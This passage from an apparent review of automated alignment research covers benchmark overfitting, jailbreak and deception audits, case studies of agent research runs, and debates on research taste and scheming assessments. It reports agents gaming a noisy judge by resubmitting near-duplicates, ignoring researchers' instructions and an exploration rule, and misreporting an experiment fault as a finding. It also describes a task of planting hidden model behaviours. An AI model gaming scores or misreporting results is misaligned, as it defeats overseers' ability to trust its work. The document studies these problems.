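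The researchers repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents, with each team scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the headroom, depending on the benchmark. When they tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

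Ranking methods by a single benchmark also rewarded the wrong behaviour, because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. The teams therefore had to reject methods that made the model refuse harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the headroom and the accepted ones 28.6%, so the rejected methods would have ranked first without this check.

Scoring several benchmarks together works better, but a top rank may still be weak evidence that a method is good. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different places on the leaderboard. A lower score means a safer model.

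| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Leaderboard winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than the median method, and the gap between them was well within the margin of error of about 0.6 on each score. On prompt injection, the median method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The leaderboard was useful for avoiding bad methods, one of which made the model more deceptive than no training did, but much less useful for choosing among good ones.

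Chen and colleagues present this as a question rather than a result, because four methods on each of two failures are too few to show the shape of the relationship. They suggest that the benchmarks may stop measuring anything the audit detects beyond a certain level, or that the small target models may be as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Audit scores might instead keep improving towards the top of each leaderboard, but too slowly for this test to detect. Auditing ten or twenty methods from the upper half of each leaderboard would help to distinguish between these explanations.

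### How many ideas to test, and when to test again

The prediction studies give a rough idea of how many candidates a team should carry forward. Suppose it has ten ideas, ranks them by predicted value, tests the top k accurately and keeps the best. If a is the average predicted value of those k ideas, in standard deviations above the mean, then

expected gain ≥ s · (r · a + √(1 − r²) · m(k))

The first term comes from the prediction, and the second comes from the information the tests add to it. As before, s is the spread of true values and m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normals.

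With r = 0.7, as for Opus 5.5, testing only the top idea gives 70% of the gain from testing all ten. Testing the top three gives at least 1.35 s, or 88% of the 1.54 s available, because a is 1.07 and m(3) is 0.85. With r = 0.36, as for Kimi K3, testing only the top idea gives 36%, and the team must test the top five to be sure of 88%. Testing a few candidates makes up for much of a judge's weakness, and agents that write up only their first choice miss this benefit.

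No one has measured r for AARs choosing between alignment methods. A team could estimate it by recording the agents' predictions and testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked ideas. These tests would also show how often the ranking puts a good idea too low, like the one AIM ranked fifth out of six.

Whether to repeat a test depends on how large the gap between the candidates is compared with the noise in a single run. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2. Two methods need to be about 8 points apart for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, or about 4 points apart with four runs of each. A team can therefore accept a 20-point lead after one run and save repeats for close decisions that matter, such as which method the other agents should build on.

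The team should also repeat an experiment that fails unexpectedly, in case a bug or a bad setting caused the failure. The team has to average the scores from the repeats, because keeping only the highest brings back the winner's curse.

Held-out tests are most useful after this, on a shortlist of several high-scoring methods from different families. Testing every method this way would waste effort on ideas that the ordinary benchmarks can already rule out. It would also encourage the team to optimise for the held-out test, which would then no longer be held out. But if the team tests only the winner, it has no alternative when the winner fails, and the deception audits suggest that a method from the middle of the leaderboard may be just as safe.

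A team that uses a held-out test to choose methods needs another test for an unbiased estimate of how well those methods perform. The Petri audits could serve this purpose in Chen and colleagues' main experiment because they played no part in choosing the methods.

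## Case studies of open-ended research runs

An idea can rank first and be tested but still drop out of the search, either because the experiment was too weak to show whether the idea worked or because the agent never came back to it. Final scores don't show when this happens, so the best evidence comes from the logs of long runs. In some of these runs, the agents had no score to follow and had to judge for themselves whether a result was good, as they would in fuzzy alignment work.

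### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two machine learning papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPU time and web access to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

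One question was about the personas of language models, meaning stable patterns of behaviour that affect, for example, how readily a model cheats during training. The agent had to find out whether changes to a model's weights could control separate traits, and whether those traits affected behaviour the agent hadn't trained. The other question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that could detect, without access to the right answers, when the model becomes less accurate on new data.

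The personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. Most of the problems arose after the agents had proposed their ideas. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents also handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault themselves.

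The grades are weak evidence of how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. There were only two papers. Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. An agent with that success rate would fail both times 49% of the time, and one with a 75% success rate would do so 6% of the time.

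The logs are better evidence, though only of what the agents did. For example, the number of hours an agent spent exploring doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. The logs can show that an agent dropped an idea and what evidence it had at the time, but not how common this is. Interpreting them still takes judgement, and the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or fixed on one approach too early. Some of the core team have also argued that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which could affect how they interpret the logs.

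### From the boldest idea to the weakest

Both agents first tested their most ambitious hypothesis on small, synthetic or hand-picked data, and moved to a less ambitious one when the test failed. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The personas agent had planned to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but dropped this claim after an early test found no effect. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

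Weak tests are especially harmful when an agent tries its boldest ideas first. Each time a good idea fails its test by bad luck, the agent moves on to something less ambitious. The last claim on the list is that nothing works, and weak tests favour it because they usually find no effect, whether or not one exists.

Suppose an idea really does improve the result by half a standard deviation, and the agent compares two groups of examples at the usual 5% significance level:

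| Examples per group | Chance of detecting the improvement | Chance of rejecting three such ideas in a row | Belief in an idea after it fails, if 30% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5% | 54% | 27% |
| 64 | 80% | 0.8% | 8% |

With ten examples per group, a failed test should barely change the agent's mind. The agents in these runs treated such failures as final.

Quick tests can still be useful, as they were for Wen and colleagues' agents. They do little harm if they can detect an effect of the expected size, or if the agent records a failed test as inconclusive and can return to the idea later.

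The agent was probably right to drop some of these ideas. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, wrote that in his own experience the signals the agent had tried don't work. But a few failures didn't justify the agent's conclusion that no signal inside the model could work. The personas idea is more likely to have been worth keeping. The reviewer, David Africa, thought that the agent failed to produce harmful behaviour, which is hard to elicit anyway, largely because the training sets were small and hand-made.

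The personas agent also committed too early after a success. It had set aside about 42 hours to compare three methods. When the first one quickly gave some positive results, the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

Sometimes an experiment doesn't test the idea it was meant to test. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had a pipeline of six agents try to produce four machine learning papers, and three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents repeatedly favoured defaults from their training data and drifted from the planned implementation under pressure to get something running. If the log then records a failure under the original idea, later agents will avoid an idea that nobody has tried.

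Agents can also mistake a fault in the experiment for a result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a test of AI on the research group Epoch AI's own work, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. The same error in an alignment experiment could easily make a sound method look useless.

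### Why a required exploration period failed

Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in pilot runs, so they added a rule that agents could not start writing their papers in the first 48 hours. A subagent could lift the restriction if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged these rules early in the run, then ignored them.

The rule had several weaknesses. It required time rather than evidence, so an agent could satisfy it by spending 48 hours enlarging an experiment it had already settled on. The personas agent did something similar when it repeated a negative finding on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The exemption also left the decision to another AI judge, and the AI reviewers in this experiment were too generous, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. The agent also followed instructions less closely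 as the run went on and its software compressed earlier context.

A scaffold could instead prevent the agent from marking an idea as rejected until the idea's test had reached a minimum size. This would address the weak tests directly, and the agent couldn't forget the rule. Kirgis and colleagues didn't try this.

### Criticism without a restart

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF never recommended accepting the agents' papers in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims, adding caveats and checks, and rerunning experiments, but neither chose a new direction. They often used subagents for other work and could have started one with no memory of the failed approaches.

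The way the criticism was presented may have contributed to this. The reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. One external reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports. The task also required a paper and gave no option to report that the project had failed, which may have made a negative result look like the safest way to finish.

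A shortage of resources doesn't explain it. The personas agent used just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%. Both finished before the original deadline, and the researchers then gave them another 24 hours. The personas agent used the extension to try a new method in one nine-hour test, and stopped when the method failed. It could evidently still come up with something new, but it did so only at the end.

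To check whether the model or scaffold had caused these failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The new agent also ran underpowered experiments and made no novel contribution, although it found a real dataset, whereas the others had relied almost entirely on synthetic changes. The researchers report no grade from the original authors for this run.

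The second agent instead spent most of its time exploring different hypotheses, and began to scale one up only after using most of its credits. The credits ran out after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The repeat therefore confirms the problem of weak tests, but not the pattern of committing too early. It also suggests that more exploration alone would not have been enough for the first agents to succeed, because an agent that tries many ideas must keep enough of its budget to test one of them properly.

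Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### One agent and a hundred experiments

A much longer run shows how an agent behaves after many successes and failures. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent spend ten weeks improving an unusual image-recognition model. It made one change at a time, kept the change if accuracy rose, and undid it otherwise. On the first benchmark, CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%:

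| Experiments | Accepted | Total gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 4 | 22.9 points |
| Next 7 | 5 | 1.6 points |
| Next 29 | 6 | 1.0 points |
| Next 21, with access to the literature | 8 | 1.5 points |

The first change accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 points. During the 29 experiments in the third row, the agent kept adjusting settings although this now brought almost no improvement. It stopped only when the researchers gave it access to the literature, asked it to base each idea on earlier work, and encouraged changes to the code. The share of experiments that changed code then rose from 5% to 76%. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't tell from this run which one mattered.

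The rule for keeping changes probably also rejected some good ideas, because it had no way to mark a change as undecided. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the measured accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Comparing two models on the same images cancels some of this noise, but random differences between training runs add more. Of the 23 changes the agent rejected in the third row, eight fell short by less than 0.15 points, while one of the changes it accepted gained only 0.01 points, which is a single image. Some of those eight may well have been improvements.

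After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It didn't try anything bold again until the researchers prompted it. It also never returned to an earlier design it had abandoned.

In the last phase, on the larger ImageNet benchmark, the agent found a small improvement from a compressed form of attention, the mechanism that lets parts of the model exchange information. Its next five proposals were all variations on this, and all failed. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should try a completely different approach, but it usually then proposed another variation. The sixth proposal was different, but its code crashed at the start. The agent fixed and resubmitted it, and the researchers then ended the programme.

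Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this caution on the workflow's rule of keeping only improvements to a single best model, which forces the agent to hill-climb. They blame the agent itself for retreating after bold attempts failed, because the rule didn't require it to. This division of blame is a judgement based on one run. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such rule and could restart at any time, but didn't, so removing the rule is probably not enough to make an agent backtrack.

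Even when an agent is right to reject a technique, that decision may not hold after the model and dataset change. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.68 points when the agent stopped training on blended images. With a larger model and a harder dataset, accuracy rose by 0.77 points when the agent reintroduced a mild form of blending. The agent began retesting such decisions only after the researchers told it to retune its training settings. Alignment researchers who test methods on small models would face the same problem when they move to larger ones.

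### Proposals for keeping bold ideas in the search

Safdar and Saadeldin suggest several changes to the workflow, none of which they tested:

- **A quota of bold ideas.** Every so many experiments, the agent must try a mechanism it hasn't tried before, however unlikely it thinks success is.
- **Several leading designs.** The agent develops a few different designs side by side, so that one early success doesn't determine everything that follows.
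- **A mixed search policy.** Most experiments improve the best design, while a minority try a neglected direction, return to an earlier branch or combine two ideas that failed separately. A simple bandit rule could choose between these options.

They also propose recording the conditions in which each finding held, so that the agent retests the most important findings when the model or dataset changes.

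A quota for bold experiments could be worthwhile even if most of them fail. If one experiment in five has to be bold, a programme of 100 experiments tests 20 bold ideas. If each idea has a 5% chance of being a real improvement, the chance that at least one is a real improvement is 64%. But if a single run reveals only half of the real improvements, the chance of finding one falls to 40%. A quota therefore works much better if each bold idea gets enough runs to show whether it is an improvement.

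The last phase of the programme already included a mild version of this. The researchers required bold changes to the model's structure, made the agent assess the novelty of each proposal, and listed five possible directions. The agent tried versions of all five, including some it had ignored earlier. Only two of the 18 experiments in this phase succeeded, possibly because the benchmark was harder. The requirement got the agent to try new directions, but the agent still relied too heavily on the one that worked.

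### Runs that compete for a high score

The agents in these studies mostly worked without rivals. Arcadia Impact's alignment team examined what happens when agents compete, using logs from three research tasks in 2026. In each run, four to six Claude agents could read one another's findings and submit their own, and a leaderboard ranked the submissions. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

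The first task was to teach a model bundles of related concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing one. Scores rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well, but the logs recorded one agent stopping its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another agent decided that differences in the score were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

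Resubmitting the same method also makes it harder for new ideas to get noticed. If an agent submits one method ten times, an equally good new method tested once has only a one in eleven chance of beating all ten scores. Agents that follow the leaderboard would tend to ignore the new method.

The second task was to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive further training. The researchers' test was too easy, and the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. The agents then built harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found one that worked. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the runs. When they repeated it with one fewer agent, the new team also built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

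Arcadia attributes this to the agents being unable to raise the score any further, which freed them to work on the actual problem. This is plausible, but the repeat doesn't test it, because both runs had the same easy test. The task may simply have suited the agents, since the harder tests were easy to build and gave clear results. Comparing teams on the same task, some with a score they could keep raising and some without, would help settle this. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had no numerical target and did badly, so removing the score is unlikely to help on every task.

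The third task was the most open-ended. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading to AI safety researchers who use Claude. An LLM judge scored the post. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had discovered that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers asked them to do better research, but the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score.

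In a second run of this task, one agent restarted with a fresh context. It stopped chasing scores and began collecting data from a forum where alignment researchers post their work, but went back to chasing scores when it lost first place on the leaderboard. A restart may help an agent escape an unproductive habit, but the benefit may not last if the incentive remains. This is one episode, so teams should test restarts before relying on them, for example by restarting randomly chosen agents at fixed times.

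The two runs of the third task also produced the same main idea. Both teams examined the code of Inspect, a framework for testing models, and calculated how much of it Claude had written. The first team ran on Fable 5 and the second on Opus 4.8, and the researchers hadn't suggested the idea to either team. A new run may therefore follow the same line of research, even with a different model from the same developer.

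### Whether newer models still give up too early

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment ran on Opus 4.8, and there are signs that later models explore better. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares models on the task of training an image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal changes, and all of their runs converged on slightly shortening the training schedule. Fable added new improvements to a stronger starting solution. However, the task has a precise score, so the comparison doesn't show whether Fable would choose better directions without one.

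Newer models can still abandon a good idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to develop a new method for the later stages of a model's training. Their results were compared with SDPO, a published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which hadn't seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours. The better of their two results achieved only 15% of SDPO's gains, after adjusting for training time.

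Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. It began implementing the method but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Unlike the ideas that Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped, SDPO was known to work on the task, so the negative results probably came from a fault in the implementation or settings. GPT-6 Astra kept going with a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score of any model. These are single runs, and the models probably remembered the method rather than invented it. An agent would have even less reason to persist with its own idea, because it wouldn't know of anyone who had made the idea work.

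*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the most recent test, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If models generally favour their own work in this way, asking one whether it has explored enough, as the 48-hour rule allowed, is unlikely to prevent it from stopping too soon.

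These tasks come from one organisation, and most of them are not alignment research. Giving Fable 5.2 the personas question under the original conditions would be a direct check, but the paper on that question has since been published, so an agent with web access could find the answer. A clean comparison needs a new, unpublished question given to both the old and new models, and reviewers who don't know which model wrote which paper.

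## Arguments about who should steer the research

When the agents in these case studies had no reliable score to follow, they often committed to an idea too early or gave up on ideas that deserved another test. A research group could respond by leaving the important choices to people. It could also make experiments cheap enough for agents to test most of the candidates, so that nobody has to choose well. The better response depends on how well people judge alignment research and how informative the tests are.

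### Replacing taste with volume

Wen et al. and Anthropic both suggest that many cheap, varied experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. If taste matters only for the results it produces, a team that can test every direction doesn't need it. A sense of elegance may even mislead researchers. Wen et al. write that estimating the probability that each label is correct sounds principled but might do worse than simple self-distillation.

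How far testing unselected ideas can replace expert selection depends on the price of an experiment. If 10% of an expert's picks succeed, compared with 2% of unselected ideas, a 90% chance of at least one success requires 22 independent attempts with the expert and 114 without. The extra 92 attempts cost $4,600 at $50 each, which is little compared with a researcher's salary, but $4.6 million if each is a $50,000 run on a production model.

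Volume also makes greater demands on the test. Suppose a test passes 80% of the methods that work and, by chance, 5% of those that don't:

| Out of 1,000 ideas | Expert's picks | Unselected ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 | 20 |
| Work and pass | 80 | 16 |
| Don't work but pass | 45 | 49 |
| Share of passing ideas that work | 64% | 25% |

If false passes are due to chance, a second test on fresh data would raise the last figure from 25% to about 84%, so testing many ideas can still be the better approach. But bad methods that pass by exploiting a flaw in the test will pass again.

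Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding data, models and metrics that agents can optimise without overfitting. Someone still has to use judgement to decide what to measure. Wen and colleagues add that even a task with a score involves fuzzy requirements at production scale, such as using hardware efficiently and fitting the existing infrastructure.

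### Steering as a fuzzy task

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people or agents can supply this judgement reliably, so they class steering as hard to supervise. Steering includes deciding which directions are worth pursuing, how to divide resources between them, and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

Their argument starts from the decision that the research has to support. Before deploying a new model, a developer needs to estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment, and they argue that it could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming:

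1. Researchers have to rely on stand-ins for dangerous behaviour and judge how much each one reveals.
2. Human judgement on such questions has systematic flaws. Agents that learn from human approval will pick up the same flaws, and their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.
3. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
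4. Agents produce more work than people can review carefully, and in future it may rest on arguments that people can't follow.
5. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead to the deployment of a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

They support the second step with cases in which whole fields backed the wrong idea. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. But such cases don't show how often scientific judgement fails, and physicists eventually corrected this mistake by experiment. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth step. If alignment researchers can find their errors safely and in time, flawed judgement will slow them down but won't necessarily lead to disaster.

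*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well people judge alignment proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

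Despite this, careful human steering could still be better than chance. One reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. All the proposals also came from one model, so many pairs may have been close in quality. But agreement can also overstate accuracy, because nobody ran the proposals and experts who agree may share a mistake.

Models did worse on the final benchmark, which contains 92 pairs with large differences in score. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. Unlike the models, the researchers had discussed the proposals, and each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Still, these results give little reason to let those models choose between alignment proposals.

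### How a large body of results can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that correct results can together support a wrong conclusion. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they can all be misleading at once.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of scheming before any tests. Each test gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model is safe and 40% of the time if it is scheming. After ten reassuring results from independent tests, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

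Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes each test as often as a safe one. After the same ten results, the probability of scheming is 2.5%, about a hundred times higher. Ten more tests of the same kind would hardly lower that probability, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false. One reassuring test that doesn't need the assumption would halve the risk to about 1.2%.

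The value of a new direction therefore depends on what existing research assumes. A team will miss this if it ranks each idea separately by its expected score or counts how many results support the same conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be more correlated than human research, because agents may share weights, training data and the biases of the reward model used to train them. Human reviewers also share biases, and papers share methods. Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others may be invisible. Papers can also depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated.

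The evidence that automated alignment researchers tend to make the same mistakes is indirect. Copies of one model tend to propose similar ideas, but similar ideas don't necessarily contain the same error, and nobody has measured how often this happens. Human researchers also share a literature and habits. The agents' mistakes are plausibly more correlated than those of humans, but nobody knows by how much.

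One possible remedy is to reduce the number of papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents periodically produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of a large body of work. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions are. People could check this smaller set more carefully. But if the original conclusions share an error, a set that predicts them well will probably contain it too.

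### Ideas that nobody can test safely

Some ideas can't be tested decisively, no matter how many resources are available. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, attributes this to a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what it does in a person.

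Capabilities research usually offers fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. It may be hard to judge a research idea, but a good one should eventually improve benchmark results or profits. If an idea fails, the company loses money and tries something else. Griffin's point is only about the feedback, since a more capable model may still be dangerous.

The most direct way to test a method for keeping a superintelligent system aligned is to build the system and see whether the method works. A failure could be catastrophic, and there might be no second attempt. Researchers can instead test the method on weaker models or ask experts whether the work looks sound, but a method could pass both checks and still fail on the superintelligent system.

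This limits the case for running many experiments. Thousands of runs on small models can show which methods work on small models, but if several do, choosing the one most likely to work on a much more capable system still takes judgement. Griffin therefore sees finding alignment tasks with fairly safe and direct feedback as a crux for whether automated alignment can keep up. Weak-to-strong supervision is one attempt to create such a task. Its feedback is safe because both models are weak, but less direct because the real problem may be harder.

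A reader replying to Carlsmith's essay draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same difference. Developers can ultimately check capabilities research against revenue or even electricity production, but they have to rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment. The reader therefore thinks capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research. This would matter most if the two kinds of research were in a race, because alignment methods have to be ready before the systems that need them.

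### Why effort moves towards problems with a score

If agents make the most progress on problems that have a score, groups that use them will be tempted to work on those problems. Chen et al. and Anthropic both chose such problems, which was sensible for early experiments.

Dividing a whole research budget according to benchmarks would leave large gaps, because no benchmark covers a failure that nobody has thought of. Baig and colleagues give detecting deception as an example of a conceptual difficulty, because it depends on working out what a model believes and intends. A benchmark can count false statements, but someone has to decide which of them are deceptive before it can measure deception.

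Suppose half of the risk from a new model comes from failures that have good benchmarks and half from everything else. Agents that remove 90% of the first half reduce the total risk by 45%. Removing the rest of the first half would reduce it by only 5 more percentage points, while removing a quarter of the second half would reduce it by 12.5. But progress on the second half wouldn't appear on a leaderboard, so a manager who compares measured results would probably keep funding work on the first.

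Training could strengthen this tendency. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators expects developers to build tests of research taste wherever results are easy to verify, and then optimise their models for those tests. It is uncertain how well the resulting skill will transfer to work that is hard to verify. If it transfers poorly, agents' productivity will grow faster on scored problems than on others, making scored problems look like an even better use of compute.

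Better measures would reduce the bias by enabling agents to work on more problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes audits such as Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment, and the company plans to improve its ability to measure subtle failures. However, Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents may eventually design the measures themselves. A hidden flaw in such a measure would affect all later research that optimises for it.

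### Using measurable work to improve the rest

Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is a serious obstacle but thinks researchers can overcome it in stages. Much alignment work resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Automating this part first would provide a huge amount of labour for improving the evaluation of the rest. For example, agents could run many experiments on whether judges reach better verdicts after hearing two models debate or after splitting a hard question into easier ones. They could also study when a model's behaviour on questions people can check predicts its behaviour on questions they can't.

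Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, such as developing threat models and overall strategies, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. People have a much weaker record of evaluating this kind of work. He expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require more of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can first build, without major conceptual advances, an AI that matches top human alignment researchers, and then use it to help with the rest.

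At that first stage, evaluators would only need to recognise research at the level of the best human experts. If they couldn't, a programme run entirely by people would have the same problem. However, people usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, while they would need separate evidence to believe this of an AI. Carlsmith also discusses the possibility that a misaligned agent deliberately withholds good ideas, rather than failing to come up with them.

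The weak point of this plan is generalising from measurable questions to other questions. Experiments on debate can use questions with known answers, but someone then has to judge whether the results apply to conceptual questions. Bowkis and colleagues add that current methods for splitting up a question don't specify how to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

Even so, they recommend experiments that fit Carlsmith's plan well. One is to give agents the notes and code from a finished project too recent to be in their training data, and compare how they continue it with what the human researchers did. This could test steering itself, at least on projects whose outcome people now understand. The two sides disagree less about what to study than about how likely it is to work.

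Anthropic suggests another way to move from measurable to fuzzy work. If automated researchers found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many domains, developers could use them to train agents to scope research projects, with people as the weak teachers. However, methods such as overlap density remove scattered errors but may keep systematic ones, the kind Bowkis and colleagues expect human judges to make.

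Wen and colleagues offer a more immediate reply to the concern about priorities. They argue that alignment research already neglects difficult questions, because time people spend on well-specified problems is time they can't spend on "vaguer, riskier bets". Agents that take over the well-specified problems would free people to work on the difficult ones.

Whether this happens depends on how people use the time they save. If agents save a researcher 20 hours a week but create 15 hours of reviewing, only five remain for the vaguer problems. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, which suggests that reviewing could easily take up that much time. A group could protect the saved hours by deciding in advance how much time to spend on problems without a score.

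### Research taste in forecasts of AI progress

People may not need to do the steering for long if AI systems' research taste improves quickly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a forecasting model in which taste is an explicit quantity. It covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Better coding lets an AI company run more experiments, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable:

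research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

A median researcher has a taste of 1. The model's median-to-top multiplier, M, is the taste of a researcher at about the 99.9th percentile, who is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The taste of a researcher or AI that is z standard deviations above the median is then roughly

T = M^(z/3.1)

If M is 4, each standard deviation of taste raises the value of an experiment by 56%. An AI three times as far above the median as the top researcher would get 64 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher, although the full model limits such extreme values. Nobody has observed taste at that level, so this figure is an extrapolation.

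A second parameter, the slope, sets how many standard deviations AI taste gains for a given increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The group behind the model, the AI Futures Project, revised its values in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its three forecasters now use these medians:

| Forecaster | Slope | Median-to-top multiplier |
|---|---|---|
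| Eli Lifland | 2.3 (previously 2.1) | 4 (previously 3.7) |
| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 |

For the same growth in effective compute, AI taste passes through the human range about 30% faster with Kokotajlo's slope than with Lifland's.

The forecasters originally estimated the slope indirectly, from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. Lifland raised both of his values because of a then-forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, which also influenced Halstead's. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable results. Kokotajlo kept his values because his slope was already higher than the others'. All these figures are personal judgements informed by limited data.

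The slope has a large effect on the forecast because an AI with better taste speeds up the research that produces its successor, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the 2025 version's median case, if only taste improved after full automation, each doubling of the speed-up in research took 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the next two would take 7.2 and 8.6 months. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity.

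Forecasters can also choose not to model research taste separately. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats taste and software engineering as one skill. Such a model doesn't require estimating a slope, but it can't represent an AI that writes excellent code and chooses poor experiments.

A figure for research taste in capabilities work may not hold for alignment. The AI Futures Project's model measures the value of research by its contribution to software efficiency, but alignment has no comparable unit for adding up progress on, say, reducing sycophancy and detecting scheming.

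The new evidence for faster progress also comes from verifiable tasks. Opus 5 matched experts on those tasks but was near chance at predicting which alignment proposals researchers preferred. The two tests differ in more than their subject, since the first used measured results and the second used opinions about written proposals. But in *TasteVal*, hiding the scores also appeared to make Opus 5 much less effective.

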